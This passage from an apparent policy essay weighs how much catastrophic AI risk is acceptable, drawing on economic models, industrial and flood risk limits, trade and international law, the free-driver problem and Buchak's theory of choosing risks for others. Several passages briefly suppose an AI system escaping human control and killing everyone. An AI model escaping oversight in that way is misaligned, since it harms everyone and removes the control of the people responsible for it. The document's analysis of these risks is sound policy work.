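If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would be above 25% for every value of γ in the table. Extra consumption is worth less to people as they grow richer, but extra years of life don't lose value in the same way. A person can weigh those years directly against the chance of dying in a catastrophe.

If Ines has two years to live without a cure and 40 with one, she could accept a 95% risk of catastrophe to get the cure and still expect to live as long as she would without it. She would actually accept at most 25%, which suggests that she cares about more than her own survival.

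By the same arithmetic, the Australian answers look very cautious. A person with 40 years left who stands to gain another 20 could accept a risk of up to one in three without lowering her life expectancy. If she valued each year 3% less than the one before, she could still accept a risk of about one in six. Yet half the Australians refused a risk of one in a hundred, even though the offer included solving climate change.

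The Australians' support for delay supports the same conclusion. Suppose AI would double consumption, and people can either use it now at a 5% risk or in ten years at a 0.5% risk. Under the simple formula, waiting is better for anyone with more than about 22 years to live, so self-interest could explain much of the 80% support. But almost nobody lives long enough to benefit personally from a 50-year delay. The majority who favoured one may have been thinking of other people, or may expect much less from AI than a doubling of consumption.

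### What the calculation leaves out

The formula counts only a person's own gains and losses. A mother with the average American's *v* might accept a 10% risk to her own life to double her income but refuse to take the same risk with her children's lives.

Extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing. When Jones gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk for unlimited consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with a γ of 2, and it approaches zero as the weight increases. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to about 91%, because future people would live longer too. This result depends on AI being the only way to get those longer lives. If ordinary medicine would produce the same gains a century later, refusing the risk would only delay them, and the case for accepting it would be much weaker.

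Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each individual faces the same chance of dying. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse. That view would lower the acceptable risk, as would greater risk aversion.

People might also be able to pay to make AI safer instead of accepting or refusing a fixed risk. Jones's later paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* considers this option. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's national income per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of national income on safety every year.

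Governments' past behaviour suggests a lower value. By the same paper's estimate, the United States gave up about 4% of its national income during the COVID-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of around 0.3%. That is about 13% of national income for each percentage point of risk, roughly an eighth of what the $10 million figure implies. The comparison is imperfect because COVID-19 mainly killed older people, who had fewer years to lose, and the restrictions did not prevent every death.

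### Limits for factories and floods

Governments set numerical limits for some hazards but have no agreed equivalent for AI. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found it unclear which thresholds would be appropriate.

Britain and the Netherlands are rich neighbouring countries, but they set very different limits on industrial risk. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the 2001 guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, treats an annual chance of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public, such as someone living near a chemical plant. The Dutch limit for homes near such a plant is 1 in 1 million a year, 100 times stricter. If a life is valued at $10 million, a person would want $1,000 a year in compensation for living with the maximum British risk and $10 a year for the maximum Dutch risk.

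A British company that meets the limit must still reduce the risk further unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The British figure is therefore the highest risk regulators will allow, and most people near a plant face much less. It does not show that the British are 100 times more tolerant of danger.

The Dutch also accept different levels of risk from different hazards. Their standard for flood defences allows an annual chance of death of 1 in 100,000, ten times the limit for chemical plants. The limit depends on the cost of safety as well as on how much people mind the danger. Much of the country lies below sea level, and strengthening hundreds of miles of dikes costs far more than moving a storage tank away from a housing estate.

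Over 40 years, the British limit adds up to a 0.4% chance of death and the Dutch limit for chemical plants to 0.004%. Both are well below the 10.4% that the formula allows for doubled consumption. But a refinery rarely doubles the consumption of a family living beside it, and the formula would also allow only a low risk in return for a small gain.

Rules for accidents that kill many people at once are a closer comparison with AI. British guidance sets a maximum annual probability of 1 in 5,000 for an accident that kills 50 or more people. The Netherlands long used a much stricter guideline, with a limit of about 1 in 2.5 million a year for 50 deaths. Under that guideline, an accident that killed ten times as many people had to be 100 times less likely.

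Neither country designed these rules for human extinction, and applying them to it gives extremely low limits. Reducing the British figure in proportion to the number of deaths would give a limit of about 1 in 800 billion a year for an event that killed eight billion people. The Dutch guideline would give about 1 in 60 sextillion (a 6 followed by 22 zeros). No developer could test an AI system thoroughly enough to show that it met either limit.

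## Risks each country can set for itself and risks it cannot

Britain and the Netherlands can set limits on the risk from chemical plants that differ by a factor of 100 because an explosion near Rotterdam does not kill anyone in Leeds. Each government chooses how much of this danger its own people face. The same arrangement could work for a harm from AI if a country can lower its people's exposure by changing its own rules. Such a risk is local, and a cautious country and a bold one can both have the level they want. If a country can't lower its exposure this way, the risk is shared, and at least one of them will have to live with a level it did not choose.

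### Which AI harms a country can keep out

A hiring program that gives women lower scores is a local risk. Belmar can forbid employers to use it, and women who apply for jobs in Belmar will be safe from it even if every company in Arden still uses it. Belmar can also stop imports of a talking toy that gives children dangerous advice. Some people will evade these bans, but Belmar can decide how much to spend on enforcing them.

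Belmar's laws do not apply to a terrorist group abroad that uses an AI system to design a virus. Belmar can stockpile vaccines and close its airports, which might save many lives once an epidemic has begun, but it can't make an epidemic less likely. If an AI system in Arden escaped human control and was capable of killing everyone, Belmar's rules would give its people almost no protection.

| Harm | What Belmar can do with its own rules | What stays outside its control |
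|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Forbid employers to use it | Very little |
| Unsafe AI toy | Stop imports | A few toys that people bring in anyway |
| Cyberattack using AI | Make hospitals fix their software and keep backups | How capable attackers abroad become |
| Misuse of a downloadable model | Forbid its use in Belmar | Copies in other countries |
| Engineered pandemic | Stockpile vaccines, close borders | The chance that it starts |
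| Loss of control in Arden | Almost nothing | The chance that it happens and most of the damage |

### Open-weight models and cyberattacks

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable computers can run the model. If banks in Belmar use such an open-weight model to decide who gets a loan, Belmar can tell them to stop. But someone in a third country could remove the safeguards from the same model and use it to plan an attack on Belmar.

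A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can withdraw it if a danger comes to light, and its government can order it to. Once the weights are public, neither can retrieve the copies. By allowing the release, Arden's government creates a danger that later governments, in Arden or elsewhere, cannot remove and can reduce only through better defences.

The harm a country suffers from cyberattacks depends largely on its own defences. Suppose attackers abroad make 1,000 attempts a year on Belmar's hospitals and 5% succeed, so 50 attacks succeed. Belmar improves its defences until only 1% succeed, and the number falls to ten. Then a new AI system lets the attackers make 10,000 attempts a year. Belmar now suffers 100 successful attacks a year and must cut the success rate to 0.1% to get back to ten.

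Belmar can still choose its level of safety, but developers and attackers abroad largely determine what that level costs. A rich country may be able to pay for safety that a poor one can't afford, so the same danger can be mostly local for Arden, which is rich, and mostly shared for Belmar, which is poor.

### Food safety and each country's own level of protection

Trade law has long dealt with local risks. The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, usually known as the SPS Agreement, does not cover AI, but it shows how countries with different risk tolerances can follow the same rules. An introduction by the WTO (2017) describes the problem as ensuring that consumers get food that is safe "by the standards you consider appropriate" while preventing governments from using safety as an excuse to protect their own farmers.

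Under the agreement, the degree of safety a government chooses is its "appropriate level of protection". According to the text published by the WTO, members may choose a higher level than international standards would provide, but Article 5 requires them to base their measures on a risk assessment.

The agreement therefore requires a government to produce evidence that a danger exists, but lets it decide how much of that danger to accept. In a 1998 dispute over salmon, WTO judges accepted that a country may even choose zero risk. Under these rules, Tomas could keep his tolerance at zero as long as he could show that there was some risk.

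A dispute over genetically modified crops tested the arrangement. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina brought a WTO case against the European Communities, the WTO's name for the European Union at the time. The American Society of International Law's note *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* explains that they objected to an alleged halt in approvals between October 1998 and August 2003 and to bans by individual European countries. The Europeans said they had a right to approve such crops only after a careful assessment. According to UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, the United States also complained that the European halt had contributed to some developing countries' decisions to restrict the crops.

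The WTO panel ruled in 2006 that all the national bans at issue broke the agreement because none rested on an adequate risk assessment (WTO, 2006). It did not decide whether the crops were safe or tell Europeans how cautious to be. Europe kept its approval system and continued to approve crops slowly. In December 2010, the WTO reported that the European Union had authorised 34 genetically modified organisms since the panel was set up (WTO, 2010), while the United States complained that the EU had approved none since August.

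The Cartagena Protocol, a 2000 treaty on living modified organisms, gives importing countries more control. Under its central procedure, "advance informed agreement", an exporter needs the importing country's consent before first shipping an organism intended for release into the environment. According to the text in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, failure to answer within 270 days does not count as consent, and the importing country can refuse even if the possible harm is scientifically uncertain. However, the treaty binds only countries that have joined it. None of the three that brought the WTO case has joined, and the panel did not apply the treaty.

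Belmar could use a similar procedure for AI products. A company that wanted to sell a medical chatbot there would have to notify the government, submit its tests and wait for an answer. This would give Belmar as much control over chatbots as it has over seeds. The procedure would not protect Belmar from a dangerous system that stayed in Arden, because Belmar would have no import to refuse.

### The duty not to harm other countries

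Governments have also had to deal with dangers that start in other countries. In the first half of the twentieth century, a smelter in Trail, Canada, sent fumes into Washington State, and an international tribunal held that Canada had to stop it from causing damage there. A 1972 United Nations declaration stated the general principle that countries may exploit their own resources but are responsible for ensuring that activities under their control do not damage the environment of other countries. The International Court of Justice later confirmed that this duty is part of international law.

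The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) turn this broad duty into a series of steps. The Commission, a group of legal experts that drafts rules for the United Nations, put the subject on its agenda in 1978, according to *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) by Pemmaraju, who led the last stage of the work. The General Assembly "took note" of the draft articles, but they have not become a treaty. Some provisions still bind countries because courts recognise them as customary law. In 2010, for example, the International Court of Justice treated an environmental impact assessment as a general legal requirement for industrial projects that may seriously harm a neighbouring country.

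The articles cover activities with a high probability of significant harm abroad and those with a low probability of disastrous harm. They would surely cover an activity with a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all 100 million people in Belmar.

It is less clear that building AI is an activity the articles cover. They apply only to harm that results from an activity's "physical consequences", a condition the Commission added to exclude the effects of economic and social policy. If Arden's AI puts Belmar's call centres out of business, the articles do not apply.

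For catastrophes, a weapons stockpile is a helpful example from the Commission. The Commission counted the risk that the weapons will explode by accident as a consequence of storing them, but not the risk that someone will use them in a war. By analogy, a terrorist's use of an AI model to make a virus might fall outside the articles, while an accident in a laboratory run by AI would probably fall within them. Loss of control resembles an accident, but a lawyer for Arden could argue that the danger comes from software, not from the physical qualities of a data centre, and no court has settled the point.

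### What the articles could require of Arden

If the articles did apply, Arden would have to license its frontier developers. Before granting a licence, it would need an assessment of the possible harm to other countries as well as to its own people. If the assessment showed a significant risk, Arden would have to notify the countries likely to be affected, send them the technical information used in the assessment and wait up to six months for their replies. A major change to an activity would also need a new authorisation. If a much more capable model counted as a major change, the wait could delay developers that release new models several times a year.

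The Commission expected most cases to involve only a few countries. But an AI catastrophe could affect every country, so Arden might have to notify nearly 200 governments.

Arden would also have to inform the public at risk, including people abroad, and find out their views. It could, for example, survey risk tolerance in Belmar. The articles do not specify how much weight the public's views should have.

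The standard of care is due diligence, meaning the effort that could be expected of a good government, and it rises with the danger. Arden could not defend weak rules on the grounds that its own citizens faced the same risk. The International Law Commission cites a nineteenth-century arbitration over the *Alabama*, a warship built in Britain for the Confederacy in the American Civil War. Britain argued that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs, and the tribunal found this too narrow. But if Arden took every reasonable precaution and a catastrophe happened anyway, it would still have met the standard.

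Belmar would have no veto. It could ask for consultations and, during them, ask Arden to suspend the activity for a reasonable period where appropriate. If the two governments still disagreed, Arden could go ahead as long as it took Belmar's interests into account. Arden could also withhold information vital to national security or to protecting industrial secrets, which might include much of what Belmar would need to check a frontier model. If the dispute continued, Belmar could insist on a fact-finding commission, but Arden would only have to consider the commission's recommendations in good faith.

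The consultations are supposed to produce an "equitable balance of interests", partly by having the two governments compare the activity's advantages for Arden with the potential harm to Belmar. Arden's 100 million people stand to gain $10,000 each a year, or $1 trillion in total. At $10 million per death, the 100,000 expected deaths in Belmar also come to $1 trillion, so Arden could argue that its gains would cover the loss within a year. Belmar could reply that it would receive little of the money and that no sum makes up for the end of a country. The articles do not settle this argument, because they list several factors to consider but give none of them priority. They also contain no numerical risk limit.

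It may also be unclear which country has these duties. The Commission gives precedence to the country where an activity takes place, so if a company from Arden ran its most dangerous system in a data centre in Belmar, Belmar could be responsible for preventing harm to everyone else. Developing countries raised a similar concern during the drafting. Pemmaraju mentions the gas disaster at Bhopal in India, where an American company controlled the chemical plant and the host country had little way of knowing the risks.

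The lawyers Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international law already requires more, and that countries have a duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They rely on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. Their argument avoids the problem of physical consequences. The Commission itself says that prevention may require precautions before the science is certain.

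But Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute what the principle requires, and courts have been wary of claims based on uncertain dangers. When Hungary tried to end a treaty on Danube dams because of possible ecological harm, the International Court of Justice found the danger too uncertain to justify it. Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, a duty to reduce the risk sets no target, so Arden could cut it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 and claim to have complied.

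### The free driver

If countries do not agree on a limit, the most risk-tolerant country that can build the technology sets the level of risk for everyone. The economist Martin Weitzman described this problem for solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is expensive, so countries are tempted to free-ride on the cuts others make. Spraying particles is much cheaper. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, cites an estimate of about $8 billion a year, which a determined country with a medium-sized economy could pay alone. The country that wants the most cooling, which Weitzman calls the free driver, can therefore set the amount for everyone.

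In Weitzman's model, each country has a preferred amount of geoengineering. The country that prefers the most, called the "free driver," sets the amount for all of them, so the others get more than they want.

For AI, the country also has to be able to build frontier systems. Suppose four countries would each accept a different annual risk of catastrophe.

| Country | Highest risk it would accept | Can it build frontier AI? |
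|---|---|---|
| Belmar | 1 in 1,000,000 | No |
| Corvia | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Arden | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| Dunmark | 1 in 100 | No |

Arden is the free driver. If it builds systems as dangerous as it is willing to accept, people in Belmar face 1,000 times the risk they would tolerate. Persuading Belmar or Corvia to be more careful would not reduce the risk from Arden. If Arden became as cautious as Belmar, the risk would fall to the 1 in 10,000 that Corvia accepts. But if Dunmark learned to build frontier AI, the risk would rise to 1 in 100. Falling costs can make the problem worse, because each new builder may be more tolerant of risk than all the existing ones.

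AI differs from geoengineering in ways that could raise the risk further. Once Arden has cooled the planet as much as it wants, a country that wants less cooling has no reason to add more. But Arden and Corvia may both build AI because both want the profits. If Arden's systems carry a risk of 1 in 1,000 and Corvia's a separate risk of 1 in 10,000, the total is about 1.1 in 1,000, slightly more than even Arden would accept. A race could raise the risk more than this, because Arden might take risks it dislikes if it expects Corvia to take them anyway.

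The free-driver comparison is also less exact because other countries can put pressure on a builder of frontier AI, for example by refusing to sell it chips. Weitzman's model leaves out such pressure and assumes that countries can't easily undo one another's geoengineering. If they could, the country that wanted the most geoengineering would not automatically set the level for everyone. Nobody can undo an extinction or recall published weights, but a country that depends on foreign chips may be unable to build frontier AI if its suppliers refuse to sell to it.

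### When everyone means well

Arden gets its way because it accepts more risk than the others. A similar problem can arise among people who all accept the same amount of risk but make different estimates of it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members want only the common good and can each take an action that affects everyone. If they all act on their own judgement, the group will take the action more often than it should, because one member who is too optimistic can take it alone.

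Suppose several laboratories could publish the same AI model, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each laboratory studies the question honestly but has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the model is safe. The chance that at least one publishes it is 10% with one laboratory, 41% with five and 65% with ten, even though each laboratory is just as careful in every case. These figures assume that the laboratories' mistakes are independent. If they all relied on the same safety tests, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and adding laboratories would raise the chance of publication less.

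Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this with the winner's curse at auctions. The winning bidder valued the item more than anyone else did, which suggests that the bid was too high. Similarly, a laboratory that is alone in wanting to publish a model could treat the others' reluctance as evidence that it has missed something. This would help only if it knew that the others had considered publishing and decided against it. It would not stop a free driver like Arden, which may have estimated the danger correctly and decided to accept it.

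*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who act without society's consent have often done good. It notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice to conform. This history is a fair reason to tolerate lone scientists and whistleblowers, but it is a poor guide to actions that might cause extinction, because nobody would be left to record a failure.

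### What people in 30 countries think of solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering is probably the closest parallel to frontier AI as a shared risk, because one country could act and everyone would live with the results. Baum, Fritz and colleagues (2024), in *Public perceptions and support of climate intervention technologies*, surveyed 30,284 people in 30 countries and 19 languages, with at least 1,000 in each country. They asked about three forms of solar geoengineering and seven ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air, such as planting trees.

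Support for nine of the ten options was higher in the Global South, broadly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, than in the Global North. The exception was planting trees, which was popular everywhere. A companion study, *Demographics shape public preferences for carbon dioxide removal and solar geoengineering interventions*, found that people living in poverty were also more supportive of almost all the options. But solar geoengineering was among the least popular options in both groups of countries, and most people knew little about it.

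People in the Global South have more to fear from doing nothing. In the survey by Baum and colleagues, 53% of respondents there had experienced a major natural disaster in the previous three years, compared with 33% in the Global North, and they expected climate change to harm them more. Like Ines, who would accept a dangerous technology for the sake of a cure, they may be more willing to take a risk because their situation is worse without the technology.

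They were also younger, with an average age of 37 compared with 45. Once the researchers adjusted for the average age of each country's population, support no longer differed significantly between North and South. This does not show that youth is the cause, because countries with young populations also tend to be poorer and hotter.

People in the Global North were more concerned about solar geoengineering's side effects and its threat to humans and nature. People in the Global South were more supportive of the technology, but more concerned that it would spread risks unequally between rich and poor countries and weaken efforts to cut emissions. They were also more likely to want an international organisation to oversee it and set standards.

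Surveys also find more hope about AI in poorer countries, but the geoengineering results give reason not to treat that hope as consent to whatever richer countries decide. Someone in Belmar could welcome AI and still object to Arden deciding how much risk to take.

The likely free drivers differ between geoengineering and AI, though. Weitzman imagines that a country such as Bangladesh or India, threatened by floods or failing harvests, might start cooling the planet over the objections of others. People with an urgent need would then be imposing a risk on the rest of the world, including the rich countries that caused much of the warming. With frontier AI, the countries best able to act alone are the United States and China, and people in Bangladesh would face a risk from systems they had no part in building.

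## Whose attitude to risk should guide a choice made for others

Suppose Arden's government wanted to choose a level of risk that was right for people in Belmar as well as for its own citizens. Even if better evidence settled how likely a catastrophe was and economists agreed on the gains, the government would still have to decide how heavily to weigh the worst outcome, and people who agree about everything else can disagree about that.

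*What we together risk* (2021) describes two climbers who agree on the odds of an accident and on how good or bad each outcome would be, but disagree about whether to go on. One of them has to choose for both. Going over the facts again won't settle the disagreement, because neither climber is mistaken about them.

### How Lara Buchak weighs a gamble

According to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, the climbers should not disagree. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, called utilities, each multiplied by its probability. People who agree on the utilities and probabilities therefore get the same total.

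The philosopher Lara Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that rational people can also differ in how much weight they give to worse outcomes. For a gamble with two outcomes, her formula is

value = *u*(worse) + *r*(*q*) × [*u*(better) − *u*(worse)]

where *u* is utility, *q* is the chance of the better outcome and *r*, the risk function, turns that chance into a weight between 0 and 1. You are certain to do at least as well as the worse outcome, so it counts in full. You have only a chance of doing better, and it is up to you how much that chance should count.

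If *r*(*q*) = *q*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*q*) = *q*², a 50% chance gets a weight of only 25%. Suppose a coin toss pays $100 for heads and nothing for tails, and each extra dollar is worth the same. A neutral person, with *r*(*q*) = *q*, values the toss at $50. A cautious person, with *r*(*q*) = *q*², values it at $25 and so would rather have a certain $30. A bold person, with *r*(*q*) = √*q*, values it at about $71.

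Buchak's example is a choice between a dull, secure job and a risky start-up. The secure job has a utility of 4. The start-up is worth 4.01 to a risk-neutral person, 4.88 to a bold person and 3.10 to a cautious person, who therefore chooses the secure job.

This kind of caution differs from γ, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses value. γ matters even when nothing is uncertain, because it determines how much better off a rich person is with another $1,000. The risk function applies only after each outcome has a value.

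A puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953 gives one reason for keeping the two apart. In the version given in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024), people tend to prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also tend to prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Both choices involve the same trade, an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million, so the two preferences can't both fit expected utility theory, whatever utilities the prizes have. Both can fit Buchak's theory. For example, they both follow if *r*(*q*) = *q*² and $5 million has twice the utility of $1 million.

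Her formula also changes the calculation of how much extinction risk a person should accept. For the average American, life is worth 6, death is worth zero, and doubling consumption adds ln 2, or 0.69. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, someone with *r*(*q*) = *q*² should accept the gamble when

(1 − *p*)² × 6.69 ≥ 6

The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − √(6 / 6.69), or 5.3%, compared with 10.4% under expected utility. It falls by about half because (1 − *p*)² is close to 1 − 2*p* when *p* is small, so the cautious person treats a small risk as if it were twice as large.

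Buchak (2019) points out in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* that attitudes to risk matter most when nobody can repeat the gamble and the worst outcome is far worse than the others. People may disagree about whether to take $4 or a coin toss that pays $10 on heads. If they could repeat the toss a thousand times, nearly all of them would choose it, because they would almost certainly average close to $5 a toss. Humanity cannot average out the risk of extinction in this way, because it cannot repeat the gamble after losing.

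### Choosing for someone whose attitude is unknown

Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder and is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly ease a pulled muscle. You could reasonably choose either treatment for yourself, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for him unless you know that he would take the risk of using heat.

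She calls the general rule the Risk Principle. When you choose for someone whose attitude to risk you don't know, assume that it is the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could have. If you do know it, use that instead. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many attitudes to risk are reasonable, and there is little hope that argument will bring everyone to the same one.
2. If you choose for someone and another option would have turned out better, you owe that person a justification.
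3. The worse the outcome, the stronger your justification has to be.
4. You can justify a risk by showing that the person would have taken it, or that no reasonable person would have rejected it as too risky.
5. If you don't know the person's attitude, you can't show that he would have taken the risk. You should therefore take only the risks that even the most cautious reasonable person would accept.

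The argument depends heavily on treating bad outcomes and missed opportunities differently. Buchak supports this with the example of a driver who finds that the rear seat belts in a carpool are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off without repairing them, but doesn't need permission to repair them and arrive late, even if all the passengers would have preferred to take the risk. Buchak admits she doesn't know why this asymmetry exists. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) also finds her justification for it incomplete.

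The carpool is a persuasive example partly because being late does so little harm. If a passenger were on her way to hospital with a heart attack, she could complain bitterly about the repair. Ines, who will die without a cure, is in a similar position when other people are cautious about AI on her behalf.

Buchak also says that the principle matches how we think we should treat one another, but people's behaviour gives it little support. According to *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, a meta-analysis found that what people choose for others has little to do with what they predict the others would choose. Depending on the situation, people are more cautious or bolder when choosing for others. Perhaps they often fail to do what they should, but their behaviour doesn't show that they regard caution as the default.

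Philosophers disagree about whether poverty strengthens the case for caution. The same paper contrasts Hecht, who thinks a bold choice can be permissible if it gives someone a chance of a minimally decent life, with Jonker, who thinks people's vulnerability is an especially strong reason for caution. Either could cite a poor farmer in Belmar as an example.

### Future generations and other strangers

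Buchak applies the principle to climate policy, where the people with most to lose cannot say what they want. In her simplified example, unlimited emissions carry a 5% chance of disaster and strict limits carry a 1% chance. For future people, a disaster has a utility of −10,000. Without a disaster, their utility is 500 under unlimited emissions and 0 under strict limits.

Unlimited emissions have a higher expected utility than limits, at −25 compared with −100. But for a cautious person with the risk function *r*(*q*) = *q*^2.5, unlimited emissions are worth about −760 and limits about −250. We don't know future people's attitudes to risk, so Buchak would have us assume that they are cautious and prefer the limits.

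The principle could give every member of a group a veto over any risk. Buchak sees some merit in this idea but doesn't endorse it, because it ignores the preferences of people who are less cautious. She makes the weaker claim that future people's preferences should count at least as much as present people's, because there are at least as many future people and they have more at stake.

People in Belmar, unlike future generations, can answer a survey about how much risk they would accept. Until someone asks them, Arden should assume, under the Risk Principle, that they are as cautious as reasonable people can be. If Arden's companies believe that people in Belmar are less cautious than that, the companies have a reason to pay for a survey.

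However, caution about the worst outcome doesn't always favour preventing extinction. Mogensen discusses an argument by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whose simplified model treats humanity's survival as a gamble that could go very well or terribly wrong. In this model, someone who wants to maximise total welfare and gives great weight to the worst possibilities should prefer voluntary human extinction to continued survival. Pettigrew takes this conclusion as a reason to doubt the method of reasoning behind it.

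Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, 2024) reply that we may not need to take other people's attitudes to risk into account at all. They also point to the non-identity problem, which arises because our choices affect who will be born. If a future person would never have existed had we been more cautious, she can hardly complain that we should have been.

### Who decides what is reasonable

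The Risk Principle would forbid almost everything if it had to satisfy people with unlimited caution. Someone who never leaves home for fear of an accident may be consistent, but Buchak calls her unreasonable because she gives too little weight to what she misses. Maximin, the rule of considering only the worst outcome, is unreasonable for the same reason.

Buchak thinks a reasonable person could care about the worse half of outcomes five times as much as the better half, but not much more, though she calls this very speculative. The figure roughly matches the extra weight that people in a 1993 study gave to the worse-off half of a group when choosing between medical outcomes.

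The table shows how moving the boundary would change the highest acceptable risk of extinction for an average American whose consumption would double. It assumes that the risk function is a power of *q*, such as *q*² or *q*³.

| Weight on the worse half of outcomes compared with the better half | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Equal (expected utility) | 10.4% |
| 3 times (*r*(*q*) = *q*²) | 5.3% |
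| 5 times (Buchak's suggestion) | 4.1% |
| 10 times | 3.1% |
| 100 times | 1.6% |

Whoever decides what counts as reasonable therefore has some control over the risk limit. If officials in Arden decided that it was unreasonable to care more than three times as much about the worse half, they could dismiss people in Belmar who cared five times as much. Buchak offers no procedure for setting the limit of what is reasonable and doubts that anyone could set it precisely.

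Trade law lets a country choose zero risk whether or not its caution is reasonable in this sense. That is easier to accept when the risk is local, since Belmar's refusal to import salmon doesn't stop anyone in Arden from eating it. When the risk is shared, one country's choice of zero risk would bind everyone.

Tomas's zero would not count if it came from looking only at the worst outcome. But if he really objects to a company gambling with other people's lives, calling his attitude to risk unreasonable would not answer his objection.

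Buchak's theory also can't easily explain the caution of the Australians who refused a 1% risk of catastrophe. Under expected utility, someone with 40 years left could accept a risk of about one in six for the 20 extra years of life on offer. The same person would still accept about 7% with the most cautious attitude that Buchak considers reasonable. To refuse 1%, they would have to give the better half of outcomes a weight of less than about 1 in 300,000, so many of those who refused probably had some other reason.

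### When people's attitudes are known

A patient has to choose between a treatment that will certainly shorten her life by two years and one with a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years. The second shortens it by 1.8 years on average, so a risk-neutral patient would choose it, but a cautious one might prefer the certain loss of two years. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* uses this example to raise the question of what a doctor should do for her.

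Buchak thinks a doctor should follow the patient's attitude to risk when it is known. But the philosopher Luc Bovens thinks a doctor can reasonably be more cautious than the patient, because the doctor would be responsible if things went badly.

The case for deferring to the patient depends partly on what an attitude to risk is. If she values safety for its own sake, a doctor who gambles with her life takes away something she values, even if the gamble succeeds. But Buchak thinks of a risk attitude as a way of pursuing outcomes, not something we value for its own sake. On that view, a doctor who gambles and wins has given the patient everything she wanted.

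The paper compares a person's attitude to risk with a shopper's habit of always picking the left of two identical lettuces. Handing him the one on the right doesn't wrong him. But the two lettuces are equally good whatever happens, whereas a gamble on someone's behalf can leave her dead when her own choice would have saved her. That seems a good reason to take her attitude to risk more seriously than the shopper's habit.

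A doctor can give each patient a different treatment, but nobody can give Belmar a 1% chance of human extinction and Arden a 10% chance. Anyone who wants to respect both countries' attitudes to a shared risk has to combine those attitudes somehow.

Pettigrew proposes averaging people's risk functions, giving more weight to those of more cautious people. Suppose everyone in Arden is risk-neutral, everyone in Belmar has *r*(*q*) = *q*², AI would double everyone's consumption, and a life is worth 6 in both countries. People in Arden would accept a 10.4% risk and people in Belmar 5.3%. Weighting the two functions equally gives a limit of 7.1%, and giving Belmar's three-quarters of the weight lowers it to 6.1%.

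Buchak leaves open whether we can infer someone's attitude to risk from the average for their nationality. But she argues that learning most people would take a risk shouldn't sway you if you know a sizeable minority would not. If she is right, even a survey that found Arden's people bold on average would not justify making a risky choice for them.

A result in economics raises doubts about the idea of a collective attitude to risk. Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, starts with two natural requirements: if everyone becomes more cautious, society should too, and if everyone prefers one gamble to another, society should as well. Hayashi proves that, for any given set of preferences among riskless outcomes, a society that meets both requirements must always adopt one individual's attitude to risk. One person's attitude then prevails even though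 everyone is deciding together, whereas the free driver imposes its attitude on others by acting alone.

### Harsanyi's case for adding up utilities

The economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments for ranking policies by people's combined utility, in papers he published in 1953 and 1955 (Mongin and Pivato, 2016, *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*).

In his first argument, Harsanyi asks you to imagine that you have an equal chance of being anyone in society. If you maximise your expected utility, you will choose the society with the highest average utility. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but believed that people in it could not assign probabilities, and so should make the worst position as good as possible. Buchak keeps Harsanyi's equal chances but gives everyone the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk. She concludes that everyone's interests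 should count, but that those of worse-off people should count for more.

Harsanyi's second argument is his aggregation theorem. In *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, Cibinel (2024) describes a later, stronger version, which assumes that individuals follow expected utility theory and adds two conditions for society. Under the unanimity condition, society should prefer one policy to another if everyone does. Under the dominance condition, one policy is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. Given these conditions and some weak technical assumptions, society must rank policies by a sum of individual utilities.

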